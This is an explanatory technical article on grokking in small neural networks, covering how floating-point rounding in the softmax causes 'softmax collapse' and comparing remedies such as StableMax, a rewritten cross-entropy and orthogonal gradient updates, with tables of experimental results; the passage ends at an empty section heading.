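# Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability: Softmax Collapse and Its Remedies

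## Grokking, cross-entropy and rounding in computer arithmetic

Grokking is a sharp rise in a neural network's test accuracy long after its training accuracy has reached 100%. Training accuracy is the share of correct answers on the examples used to adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Test accuracy is the share on examples kept out of training. A network with perfect training accuracy and chance-level test accuracy has memorized its examples. In grokking, more training on those examples improves test accuracy, sometimes only after hundreds of thousands of further steps, although it would not ordinarily be expected to help. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) proposed an explanation that rests partly on how computers round numbers.

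### Addition modulo 113

The paper's main task is addition modulo 113. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 100 and 50 give 37. There are 113² = 12,769 possible pairs. In the main experiments, Prieto and colleagues trained on 40% of them, about 5,100 pairs, and tested on the rest.

Each number enters as a one-hot vector, a list of 113 entries with a 1 in the position that marks the number and 0 everywhere else. This encoding carries no arithmetic information, so 57 is no closer to 58 than to 3. The network is a small multilayer perceptron (layers of simple units, each layer fully connected to the next) with two hidden layers of 200 units each. It still has about 108,000 weights, roughly twenty for every training pair, so it can easily memorize the pairs. When Prieto and colleagues replaced the one-hot vectors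 with a random string of 14 bits for each integer, memorizing became harder, and training and test accuracy rose together.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) discovered and named the effect in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to fill in the missing entries of operation tables. In their best-known run, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely moved until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up.

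The delay before generalization depends steeply on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues trained on 25–30% of the entries in another table, for the composition of permutations of five objects, and found that cutting the training data by 1% lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%. With plenty of data, the two accuracy curves stay close together and there is little grokking.

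In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the possible input pairs. The network generalized after about 10,000 passes through the training set. They analyzed its internal computation and found that it converts each number to a rotation and adds the angles, so the late accuracy comes from a working method for modular addition.

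### The delay and the need for weight decay

Prieto and colleagues set out to explain two things. One is the delay itself. A network that fits every training example has, on the face of it, nothing left to learn from them, yet something goes on changing for thousands of steps before test accuracy moves. The other is that without regularization the rise often never comes, unless the training set is large. Regularization is any device that restrains the fit to the training data. The usual one here is weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every training step. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, give the rule as

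θ ← (1 − λ)θ − α∇f(θ)

where θ is the list of all weights and f is the loss, the measure of error that training lowers. The gradient ∇f is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, the learning rate α sets the length of the step, and λ sets the strength of the decay. In most software the learning rate multiplies the decay as well. The common choice of λ = 1 with a learning rate of 0.001 therefore takes a thousandth off every weight at each step.

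Results differ on whether networks grok without weight decay. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking on their task without weight decay or some other regularization, but the network in Power and colleagues' million-step run grokked without weight decay. The most likely reason is the amount of data, since Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the table and Power and colleagues on 50%, though the operations and networks also differed. Prieto and colleagues trained a perceptron on 40% of the pairs with ordinary cross-entropy and no weight decay, and it stayed at chance level on the test pairs. Even when a network can grok without weight decay, using it greatly reduces the data needed. Power and colleagues needed less than half as many examples with it as with most of the other interventions they tried.

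Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained a perceptron and a transformer on addition modulo 97 under several settings. They used only 20% of the pairs for training, ran for up to 400,000 steps, and measured the number of steps between training accuracy reaching 99% and test accuracy reaching 99%. They ran each setting three times from different random starts. The perceptron used SGD, which is plain gradient descent (here with momentum), and the transformer used AdamW, which rescales each gradient.

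| Network and optimizer | Weight decay λ | Runs that grokked | Mean delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, SGD | 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | no grokking within 400,000 |
| Perceptron, SGD | 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 |
| Perceptron, SGD | 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 |
| Perceptron, SGD | 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 |
| Perceptron, SGD | 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 |
| Perceptron, SGD | 0.002 and 0.005 | 0 of 3 each | failed to memorize |
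| Transformer, AdamW | 0.01 | 0 of 3 | no grokking within 400,000 |
| Transformer, AdamW | 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 202,667 |
| Transformer, AdamW | 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 35,333 |
| Transformer, AdamW | 1 | 3 of 3 | 44,000 |
| Transformer, AdamW | 2 | 3 of 3 | 65,333 |
| Transformer, AdamW | 5 | 3 of 3 | 24,000 |

The perceptron has a narrow useful range of λ. It grokked fastest at λ = 0.001 and could not fit its training pairs at λ = 0.002. The transformer tolerated larger values, but its apparent optimum at λ = 5 is doubtful. When Manir and Rupa repeated that setting with five runs, the mean delay was 50,800 steps, the same as for their five runs at λ = 1.

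The perceptron runs that failed to grok at the weak end, with λ = 0.00001, may simply have been slow. The perceptron's delay is close to inversely proportional to λ, and the product of the two is between 19 and 25 at every setting where any run grokked. If the same proportion held at λ = 0.00001, the delay would be two million steps or more, at least five times the budget. The sweep is good evidence that weight decay governs the timing of grokking, but it doesn't show whether the networks that failed to grok were still learning slowly or had stopped learning, as Prieto and colleagues claim happens without weight decay.

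Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, found a similar pattern when training on half of the modulo-97 table. His four-layer transformers almost never grokked below a λ of about 0.016, nearly always did by 0.1, and collapsed at 10. As λ rose from 0.1 to 2, the time to grokking fell from 1,090 passes through the data to 83. The lower threshold is again specific to the training length used.

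### Logits, the loss and the optimizer

For each pair the network produces 113 raw scores, one for every possible answer. These scores are the logits, and the network's answer is the class with the highest one. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. With zₖ for the logit of class k, the probability of that class is

qₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, is minus the log of the probability that softmax gives to the correct class t:

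L = −log qₜ = −zₜ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Differentiating the right-hand form gives the gradient for each logit, which is the predicted probability minus the target, where the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A training step therefore pushes the correct logit up and the other 112 down. Since the probabilities and the targets each sum to 1, the 113 entries of the gradient sum to zero.

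Accuracy depends only on which logit is highest, while the loss also depends on how far that logit is above the others. Suppose the correct logit is 10 and the other 112 are all 0. The correct class then has a probability of about 0.995, and the loss is about 0.005. Doubling every logit leaves the answer the same but lowers the loss to about 0.00000023. A network with 100% training accuracy can therefore keep lowering its loss without changing any of its answers, which Prieto and colleagues call naïve loss minimization. In exact arithmetic the loss never reaches zero, so it can always fall further.

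The gradient shrinks along with the loss, and under plain gradient descent the steps shrink too. Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced Adam, an optimizer that largely avoids this. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and divides it by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, so making all gradients a thousand times smaller leaves the step almost unchanged. A small constant ε in the denominator, 10⁻⁸ by default, limits this effect. A steady gradient of 10⁻⁶ produces 99% of the full step, but one of 10⁻¹⁰ produces only about 1%. Prieto and colleagues found that in some of their runs, too large an ε ended learning before rounding in the softmax did.

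AdamW, the variant of Adam that Loshchilov and Hutter proposed, applies weight decay separately from Adam's rescaling of the gradient. If the decay were part of the gradient, Adam would rescale it too, and weights with large gradients would shrink less than the rest. AdamW instead shrinks every weight at the same rate, however small the gradient of the loss is, so the decay stays at full strength long after memorization.

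### Floating-point numbers and absorption

Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point form, as a sign and a significand multiplied by a power of two. The significand holds a fixed number of binary digits, and the exponent sets the position of the binary point. Precision is therefore relative, and neighbouring numbers are closer together near 0 than near 1. In float32, the common 32-bit format, the significand has 24 bits and the first number after 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³, or about 1.00000012. Near 0, float32 can represent values as small as about 10⁻³⁸, as Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) point out in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*. But a value below roughly 10⁻⁷ is lost to rounding when the computer adds it to 1.

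This disappearance is an absorption error, in which adding a small number to a much larger one leaves the larger one unchanged. To add two numbers, the processor lines up their binary points and rounds the sum to the length of the significand. In float32, adding 2⁻²⁵ to 1 returns 1, because the exact sum lies only a quarter of the way from 1 to the next available number and rounds back down. Float32 represents 2⁻²⁵ exactly, but its sum with 1 needs more digits than the format has. The result also depends on the order of the additions. Adding 2⁻²⁵ to 1 a million times, one addition after another, still gives 1, while summing the million copies first and then adding 1 gives about 1.03.

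The experiments on grokking repeatedly use float32, bfloat16 and float64. Bfloat16 is a 16-bit format with about the same range as float32 but far fewer digits of precision, and float64 uses 64 bits.

| Format | Significand | Gap between 1 and the next number | Largest number that vanishes when added to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 bits | 2⁻⁷ ≈ 0.008 | 2⁻⁸ ≈ 0.004 |
| float32 | 24 bits | 2⁻²³ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
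| float64 | 53 bits | 2⁻⁵² ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2⁻⁵³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

Prieto and colleagues put the float32 limit at 2⁻²³, but it is actually 2⁻²⁴. Ordinary arithmetic rounds to the nearest available number, so anything more than half a gap above 1 rounds up. The factor of two doesn't affect their argument, which depends on the sum inside the softmax being an addition of this kind. Once the network is confident, that sum has one large term for the correct class and 112 very small ones.

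"Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability" argues that after a network memorizes its training data, its logits keep growing without changing any answer, and that this growth delays generalization. Without regularization, the logits grow until rounding in the softmax sum sets part of the gradient to zero, which the paper calls softmax collapse. Learning then stops, often before the network has generalized at all.

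## How rounding errors in the softmax stop learning

Prieto and colleagues use floating-point arithmetic to show that large logits lead to collapse. They rely on experiments, some of them rough, for their claims that updates after memorization mostly scale up the logits and that collapse is what stops generalization.

### Updates that scale up the logits

Formally, naïve loss minimization (NLM) is movement in a direction d that lowers the training loss while multiplying all logits, on every input x, by the same factor c > 1:

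f(θ + d; x) = c f(θ; x)

Here f(θ; x) is the list of logits that a network with weights θ produces for input x. The factor is the same for every input, so the answers don't change on either the training or the test pairs.

Such a direction always exists in a homogeneous network, meaning one where f(cθ; x) = c^L f(θ; x) for every positive c. Networks of ReLU units without bias terms have this property. A ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0, so multiplying its input by c multiplies its output by c. Each layer of weights contributes one factor of c, so L is the number of layers. The perceptron in the main experiments has three layers of weights. Without biases, making every weight 10% larger would multiply its logits by 1.1³, or about 1.33.

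Scaling up the logits lowers the loss on an example that the model classifies correctly. The loss on one example is log(1 + Σ exp(zⱼ − zₜ)), where zₜ is the correct class's logit and the sum runs over the wrong classes. If zₜ is the highest logit, every difference zⱼ − zₜ is negative, so multiplying the logits by c > 1 shrinks every term in the sum. On a misclassified example, at least one term grows. At 100% training accuracy no misclassified examples remain, so enlarging θ lowers the loss on the whole training set.

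Prieto and colleagues tested whether training moves this way by computing the cosine similarity between each layer's weights and its negative gradient. A value of 1 means that the two point in the same direction. For random directions in a layer with 22,600 weights, the size of the perceptron's output layer, the similarity would typically be below 0.01. It rose quickly once the networks had memorized their training pairs, reaching 0.9 in the output layers. In a one-layer transformer, the alignment was strongest in the matrices that read in the numbers and produce the logits, and still substantial in the layers between.

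When the gradient and the weights have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the part of the gradient at right angles to the weights is still 44% as long as the whole gradient, and that part can change the model's answers. This similarity was also measured for the gradient, but Adam's rescaling changes the direction of the step. If the gradient were exactly parallel to a layer of normally distributed weights, Adam's step would have a similarity of about 0.8 to those weights. Training therefore mostly scales the weights at this stage, but useful learning has not ended.

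Bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums, break homogeneity. Multiplying all parameters of a three-layer network by c multiplies the output biases by c but the signal through all three layers by c³, so the logits no longer grow in proportion and scaling up the parameters is not guaranteed to lower the loss. Prieto and colleagues still saw very similar alignment in perceptrons with and without biases. This may be partly because the last layer is linear in all their networks, so multiplying its weights and biases by c multiplies the logits by c, whatever the earlier layers do.

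Lyu and Li (2019) had already proved, in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, that once the loss of a homogeneous network falls below a threshold, further training drives the loss towards zero and the weight norm towards infinity. For ReLU networks, the proof covers only the limit of infinitely small steps. The weights also change direction as they grow. Lyu and Li describe this change with the normalized margin. They take the gap between the correct logit and the highest incorrect logit on the training example where that gap is smallest, then divide it by the L-th power of the weight norm to remove the effect of scale. This margin trends upward overall, so training keeps changing the solution long after the network has fitted every example.

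All this holds in exact arithmetic. Prieto and colleagues argue that on a real computer the growth in scale eventually stops the turning early. Lyu and Li ran into this difficulty when they trained an image classifier on handwritten digits and raised the learning rate as the loss fell. After 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set), the loss was about 10⁻⁸⁸², far below the smallest number that float64 can hold. To handle losses this small, they converted the logits to float64, computed log(1 + x) with a routine that avoids rounding the sum, and tracked the logarithm of the loss. Between epochs 38 and 10,000, the normalized margin grew about twentyfold, while test accuracy fell from 99.3% to 99.1%. A rising margin therefore doesn't guarantee better generalization, though this network generalized well from the start and had little to gain.

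The theorem also predicts that, under a fixed learning rate, the weight norm grows very slowly, only as the L-th root of log t, where t is training time. The loss falls little faster than 1/t, so each further tenfold reduction takes nearly ten times as long as the last. But networks in grokking experiments reach extreme logits within thousands of steps, because Adam's updates stay large while the gradient shrinks.

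*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) has since extended the result to ReLU networks with bias terms. The proof covers two classes with an exponential loss, and it requires the training loss to become small enough to offset the departure from homogeneity. Its conditions exclude softmax attention and normalization layers, so for transformers the measured alignment is still the main evidence.

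### From large logits to a zero gradient

What matters for collapse is the logit margin m, the correct class's logit minus the log of the summed exponentials of all the others:

m = zₜ − log Σ exp(zⱼ), summed over j ≠ t

Dividing every term of the softmax by exp(zₜ) turns its denominator into 1 + e⁻ᵐ. The correct class's probability is then 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the gradient for the correct logit is

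1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) − 1 = −e⁻ᵐ/(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

The two sides are equal in exact arithmetic, but standard software computes the left one, which requires adding e⁻ᵐ to 1. Once e⁻ᵐ is small enough for absorption, the sum rounds to 1. The computed probability is then 1, the loss is log 1 = 0, and the correct class's gradient is 1 − 1 = 0, a failure called softmax collapse. It begins when the margin reaches the number of binary digits in the significand times log 2, a threshold that Barron and colleagues call a precision cliff.

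| Format | Margin at which collapse begins | True loss at that margin |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 5.5 | 0.004 |
| float32 | 16.6 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| float64 | 36.7 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

In bfloat16, the computed gradient becomes zero once the correct class reaches a probability of only 99.6%, which ordinary classifiers routinely do. The gradient is already inaccurate just before that threshold. In float32, for example, a true gradient slightly larger than 6 × 10⁻⁸ in magnitude is computed as 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, about twice its true value, because the sum in the softmax rounds up to the next representable number. If the margin between the correct class's logit and the others grows slightly, the computed gradient becomes zero.

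Barron and colleagues use a three-class example with logits (9, −9, −9), where the first class is correct. The margin is 18 − log 2, or about 17.3, just past the float32 threshold. The true gradient is about −3.0 × 10⁻⁸ for the correct logit and about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ for each wrong logit, so the three add up to zero. In float32, standard code returns 0 for the correct class and the right values for the other two. Those two are still accurate because each is a small number divided by the sum, and float32 represents small numbers accurately. They stay above zero until the margin m is about 88, where the exponentials become too small for the format.

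Deep-learning libraries already subtract the largest logit from all of them before taking exponentials, because exp(z) overflows float32 when z is above about 88. This doesn't prevent collapse, which depends on the ratios between the exponentials, because subtraction divides every exponential by the same number and so keeps those ratios the same. In the example, the logits become (0, −18, −18) and the exponentials become 1, 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁸.

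With 113 classes, the order of addition also matters. Suppose all 112 wrong logits are equal. If the processor sums their terms before adding them to the correct class's term, which is 1, float32 rounding removes that sum only when the correct logit is about 21.4 above the others. If it instead adds the wrong terms to the 1 individually, rounding removes each one, and a lead of 16.6 is enough.

Collapse also occurs outside modular arithmetic. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports on an image classifier trained in small batches without weight decay. After a million steps, about half of its training examples had a loss of exactly zero. In a language model with 110 million parameters, about 4,000 of the roughly 130,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in each training step had a loss of exactly zero. These were predictable tokens, such as those in "example.org" or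 in form fields for first and last names.

### Collapse and the end of generalization

In the main test of whether collapse stops generalization, Prieto and colleagues trained the perceptron on modular addition for 20,000 epochs without weight decay. They varied the size of the training set (40%, 60% or 70% of the pairs) and the precision of the softmax (float16, float32 or float64). Float16 has an 11-bit significand, so its threshold is a margin of about 7.6. At every epoch they counted the examples for which the softmax sum equalled the correct class's term alone.

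When trained on 60% of the pairs, the network began to generalize, then stopped when softmax collapse began. Collapse came later in float64 than in float32, and test accuracy rose further before it stopped. In float16, collapse came earlier and final accuracy was lower. These runs differed only in the precision of the softmax, so the result is hard to explain without rounding errors.

When the network trained on 40% of the pairs, collapse came before any progress on the test pairs, and the network did not grok even in float64. Prieto and colleagues correctly reply that higher precision only postpones collapse, but this part of the experiment doesn't show whether the network collapsed too early or would never have generalized anyway. Their better evidence for the small training set is that the network grokked on it with StableMax, their replacement for softmax. *What Does the Weight Norm Control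 in Grokking?* (2026) describes a case that points the other way, in which a float32 run grokked at about 25,000 steps with a collapse rate of 31%, while the matching float64 run had not grokked after 60,000.

Prieto and colleagues also induced something like softmax collapse in a network that would otherwise have generalized. From epoch 6,000, they multiplied the correct class's logit by 0 at every step. No gradient passes back through a multiplication by 0, so the correct class no longer contributed to the updates. Test accuracy then stopped improving, much as it does when collapse occurs naturally.

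As described, this test is rough because it changes the logit as well as its gradient. In Barron and colleagues' example, the logits would become (0, −9, −9), and the gradient for each wrong class would rise from 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, about 8,000 times its proper size. Natural collapse barely changes those gradients, and a change this large might stop generalization by itself. Setting only that logit's gradient to zero, without changing the logit, would have been a cleaner test.

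The pattern could also have come from AdamW, which favours some solutions over others. Prieto and colleagues therefore repeated the precision experiment with SGD, dividing the learning rate at each step by the norm of the full gradient so that every step had the same length. Softmax collapse again stopped generalization.

In the SGD runs, the weights should have kept moving after test accuracy stalled. Prieto and colleagues write that zero terms in the gradient halt updates in every direction, but the wrong-class gradients survive collapse, and dividing by the norm scales even a tiny gradient up to a full step. Collapse removes most of the pull towards the correct answer. In exact arithmetic, the upward push on the correct logit equals the total downward push on the 112 others. After collapse, only the downward pushes remain, so the push on the correct logit, measured against the average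 push on all 113, is 1/113 of what it should be.

Liu and colleagues studied how the gradients that remain after collapse change the weights. Under plain gradient descent in exact arithmetic, the gradients for the classes cancel, so the average of the output layer's weight vectors across classes stays constant. After collapse they no longer cancel, and the average weight vector and the average activity of the last hidden layer drift in opposite directions, each making the other grow. Liu and colleagues prove that both grow exponentially under idealized assumptions about how the classes are arranged. In their runs, this drift caused an instability that disappeared when they switched only the loss computation to float64. Some of the late growth in weights and logits is therefore an effect of collapse, although Prieto and colleagues treat that growth only as its cause.

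### Why grokking tasks are prone to collapse

Collapse requires a network to fit its training examples with a very wide margin, and the standard grokking tasks make that easy. They have few examples and no label errors, and the network has many weights per example. With a smaller training set, the network memorizes the examples sooner and its logits reach the threshold sooner, which matches the order in which the runs with 40%, 60% and 70% of the pairs collapse.

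One-hot inputs help as well. They give each number its own 200 first-layer weights for each of the two positions, so the network can adjust its response to 57 without changing its response to 58. Prieto and colleagues replaced the one-hot vectors with random 14-bit codes, which shrank the input from 226 entries to 28 and made different numbers share first-layer weights. The delay disappeared without any regularization, and the network generalized within about 1,000 epochs.

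The codes are random, so they can't have revealed anything about arithmetic. The network also still had enough capacity to memorize, with about 68,000 weights, more than five for every pair in the table. The result is good evidence that the delay comes from how the inputs are encoded and how easily the network memorizes them, rather than from modular addition itself. It is weaker evidence about collapse, because the new codes changed both the size of the first layer and the way numbers share weights.

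### Updates too small to count

Even when the gradient computed through the softmax is nonzero, the weight update can be lost to rounding. Near 0.1, neighbouring float32 numbers are about 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so a weight of 0.1 doesn't change if the step is smaller than half that distance. With a learning rate of 0.01, this happens for any gradient below about 3.7 × 10⁻⁷. Prieto and colleagues measured the effect in a perceptron trained with SGD on 30% of the pairs. As the gradient shrank, the share of updates lost this way rose substantially, while the number of gradients that were exactly zero stayed about the same.

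A more precise softmax does not prevent absorbed updates, because these are lost to rounding when they are added to the weights. If collapse is the only obstacle, plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate should eventually generalize once collapse is prevented, but absorbed updates kept Prieto and colleagues from showing this.

Adam mostly avoids the problem by enlarging small gradients, but its constant ε limits how far it can do so. Barron and colleagues find that once the margin exceeds about log(1/ε), Adam's steps shrink along with the gradient. For the default ε of 10⁻⁸ this limit is 18.4, slightly above the float32 threshold of 16.6 but only half the float64 threshold of 36.7. A float64 run with the default ε will therefore become very slow long before its softmax collapses. This may explain the runs in which Prieto and colleagues saw too large an ε end learning before collapse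 did. It also complicates any comparison of precisions that leaves ε at its default.

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* also reports that replacing the PyTorch library's built-in log-softmax with a simple custom version let networks keep learning after the computed loss had reached exactly zero, and improved their results on grokking tasks. Learning still stopped eventually. The paper attributes the difference to how PyTorch computes gradients for functions with no explicitly defined backward pass, so the point at which learning stops depends on the code as well as the number format.

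## StableMax, ⊥Grad and a rewritten cross-entropy

If rounding error in the softmax stops generalization, removing it should let a network grok without weight decay. Prieto and colleagues tested this with StableMax, a replacement for softmax that collapses only at far larger logits. They also designed ⊥Grad, an update rule that removes weight scaling from the gradient, to test whether that scaling causes the delay in generalization. In October 2026, Barron and colleagues fixed the rounding error directly. Their fix is a cleaner test than StableMax because it leaves the loss function unchanged.

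### StableMax

StableMax replaces the exponential in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 for x ≥ 0, and s(x) = 1/(1 − x) for x < 0

The probability of class k becomes s(zₖ) / Σⱼ s(zⱼ), and the loss is still minus the log of the correct class's probability. For a logit of 10, s is 11, while the exponential is about 22,000. StableMax is equivalent to replacing each positive logit x with log(x + 1) and each negative one with −log(1 − x), then applying ordinary softmax. A logit of 100 becomes 4.6, and −100 becomes −4.6.

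Suppose a network with 113 classes gives the correct class a logit of a and every other class −a, and the processor sums the wrong classes' terms first. Softmax in float32 then collapses when a reaches about 10.7, which puts the correct logit about 21.4 above the others. Under StableMax, the wrong classes' terms add up to 112/(a + 1)² times the correct class's term, and this ratio falls to the float32 limit of 2⁻²⁴ only when a is about 43,000. Collapse is still possible, but the logits must be about 4,000 times larger.

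With StableMax and no weight decay, the perceptron grokked when trained on 40% of the pairs modulo 113, where ordinary cross-entropy had left it at chance level. It also grokked on sparse parity, where the network must tell whether a few unknown positions in a string of bits contain an odd or even number of 1s. The weight norm rose substantially during these runs, although with weight decay it usually falls as the network generalizes. In a rough check, Prieto and colleagues found that the output weights learned for addition were concentrated on a few frequencies, much like those Nanda and colleagues found in a network trained with weight decay.

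These results fit the rounding explanation, but they don't isolate the effect of rounding, because StableMax also changes the loss function. In the example with 113 classes and a = 10, softmax gives the correct class a probability of 99.99998%, while StableMax gives it only 52%. The loss and its gradient therefore stay large for much longer under StableMax, which could help a network keep learning even with exact arithmetic. Adam compensates for the gradient's overall size, but not for how the loss divides it among the training examples. Softmax concentrates the gradient on the examples with the smallest margins far more than StableMax does.

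StableMax also depends on the absolute level of the logits, whereas softmax depends only on the differences between them. With two classes and logits of 10 and 9, softmax gives the first class 73% and StableMax gives it 52%. Subtracting 9.5 from both logits leaves the softmax figure at 73% but raises the StableMax figure to 69%. Training with StableMax therefore favors pushing wrong logits below zero in a way that training with softmax does not.

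### A cross-entropy without the rounding error

Standard code computes the correct logit's gradient as 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) − 1, which rounds to zero at collapse. The rewritten cross-entropy of Barron and colleagues uses an equal expression:

−e⁻ᵐ/(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

The denominator still rounds to 1, but e⁻ᵐ is also in the numerator, so the result is almost exactly −e⁻ᵐ. In float32 this works up to a margin of about 88.

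In code, Barron and colleagues subtract the correct class's logit from each wrong class's logit and sum the exponentials of these differences. They then compute the loss with log1p, a standard routine that returns log(1 + x) accurately for small x. Since the correct logit enters only through these differences, its gradient is minus the sum of the other gradients, so the total stays at zero. Their first published code returned invalid gradients when every logit but one was effectively minus infinity. In *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Maaz (2026) found the error, and Barron and colleagues have since corrected it. Their experiments had used different code.

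They trained a two-layer perceptron on a² + b² modulo 97 in float32 without weight decay. They set Adam's ε to 10⁻¹⁶, small enough to keep its steps at full size well past the collapse threshold. Test accuracy rose to 61% with both the standard and the rewritten cross-entropy. The margins reached the threshold around step 1,250. With the standard loss, a spike in the training loss then cut test accuracy to 23%, while with the rewritten loss it kept rising to 85%. On a³ + b modulo 97, a similar spike cut test accuracy with the standard loss from 60% to 21%.

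The two losses are the same function in exact arithmetic, and the runs began to differ just where rounding sets in, so rounding almost certainly caused the difference. This is stronger evidence than the success of StableMax. But these networks were already generalizing when they reached the threshold, and their accuracy then fell sharply, whereas it levelled off in the runs by Prieto and colleagues. A harder test would be addition with 40% of the pairs, where the perceptron collapses before it makes any progress on the test pairs.

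Barron and colleagues also compared several remedies with weight decay switched on. They trained a one-layer transformer on half of the pairs for addition modulo 31, with λ = 1, for 10,000 epochs. One remedy, zero-sum projection from Liu and colleagues, subtracts the mean of the logit gradient from each of its entries so that they again sum to zero. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with the spread over three to five runs, and the final logit margin for the middle value of ε.

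| Loss and precision | ε = 10⁻⁸ | ε = 10⁻¹² | ε = 10⁻¹⁶ | Margin at ε = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten, bfloat16 | 100.0 ± 0.1 | 99.8 ± 0.2 | 98.9 ± 2.4 | 27.4 |
| Rewritten, float32 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 99.6 ± 0.7 | 99.0 ± 2.3 | 27.4 |
| Rewritten, float64 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 99.5 ± 1.1 | 99.0 ± 2.0 | 27.4 |
| Standard, bfloat16 | 93.3 ± 7.4 | 94.9 ± 4.9 | 94.2 ± 8.3 | 5.6 |
| Standard, float32 | 94.3 ± 5.4 | 96.4 ± 5.1 | 96.5 ± 4.3 | 15.1 |
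| Standard, float64 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 ± 0.1 | 97.2 ± 3.2 | 27.4 |
| StableMax, float32 | 97.3 ± 4.7 | 95.6 ± 2.0 | 97.3 ± 4.3 | 5,661 |
| StableMax, float64 | 97.4 ± 4.2 | 96.7 ± 5.3 | 95.6 ± 2.7 | 21,252 |
| Zero-sum projection, float32 | 97.9 ± 3.2 | 48.9 ± 2.6 | 49.3 ± 2.5 | 18.9 |

With weight decay, the network still grokked under the standard loss, and rounding lowered its accuracy by only a few points. Most of these gaps are no larger than the spread between runs, so no single comparison is decisive. But the rewritten loss did about equally well in all three formats, and it beat the standard loss in bfloat16 and float32 at every value of ε.

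StableMax did slightly worse than the rewritten loss, more likely because it changes the loss function than because of rounding. StableMax did no better in float64 than in float32, and its average margins, though in the thousands, were too small for collapse.

Zero-sum projection failed at the two smaller values of ε. After collapse, it gives the correct logit only 1/31 of its proper upward push.

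### ⊥Grad

Under StableMax or the rewritten loss, a network can still lower its loss by scaling up its logits. ⊥Grad (read "ortho-grad") acts on this scaling by removing the part of the gradient that is parallel to the current weights:

∇⊥L = ∇L − (θ·∇L / θ·θ) θ

The update is then θ ← θ − α∇⊥L. For example, if the weights are θ = (3, 4) and the gradient is (−2, −1), then θ·∇L = −10 and θ·θ = 25, so the part of the gradient parallel to θ is −0.4θ = (−1.2, −1.6). Subtracting it leaves (−0.8, 0.6), which is at right angles to θ. Gradient descent would have moved the weights in the direction (2, 1), mostly along θ and away from the origin, while ⊥Grad moves them in the direction (0.8, −0.6).

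A small enough step along −∇⊥L lowers the loss unless ∇⊥L is zero. The gradient is the sum of ∇⊥L and a multiple of θ, and ∇⊥L is perpendicular to θ, so ∇L·∇⊥L = ‖∇⊥L‖², which is the rate at which the loss falls along −∇⊥L. In the example, both sides equal 1. When ∇⊥L is zero, either the gradient has vanished or it is parallel to the weights, and ⊥Grad stops. Hedges (2025), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration*, proved that the rule converges to such a point if the loss is smooth and the learning rate is small enough.

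The proof doesn't cover the version that Prieto and colleagues used in practice. As Hedges notes, their code projects each layer separately and then stretches the result to the length of the original gradient. When the gradient and the weights have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the stretching makes the perpendicular part about 2.3 times as long. ⊥SGD, the version built on plain gradient descent, therefore also takes larger useful steps than SGD at the same learning rate.

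⊥Grad doesn't hold the weight norm fixed either. A step perpendicular to θ makes θ slightly longer, so with α = 0.1 the squared norm in the example rises from 25 to 25.01. In ⊥AdamW, Adam rescales each entry after the projection, so the final step may not be perpendicular to the weights. Adam's first step would change (−0.8, 0.6) into a step along roughly (1, −1), which shortens θ slightly.

⊥Grad worked very well on the grokking tasks. A one-layer transformer trained with ⊥SGD on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 iterations, without weight decay. Prieto and colleagues also compared ⊥Grad with AdamW on modular addition, using a perceptron and several strengths of weight decay. Stronger decay shortened the delay before generalization up to a point, but at a strength of 8 the network no longer generalized fully. ⊥Grad was faster than the best AdamW setting and had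 no decay strength to tune. Its training and test accuracy reached 100% at almost the same time, whereas the networks with weight decay memorized the training data first.

Prieto and colleagues conclude that scaling up the logits delays generalization. The speed of ⊥Grad supports this, but ⊥Grad also affects training before memorization, which their explanation doesn't cover. They measured strong alignment between gradient and weights in the stage after memorization. A network trained with ⊥Grad hardly passes through that stage, so the projection must already have changed what the network learned while it was still making mistakes on the training pairs. Switching ⊥Grad on only after memorization would test the explanation more directly.

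### Other ways to limit the logits

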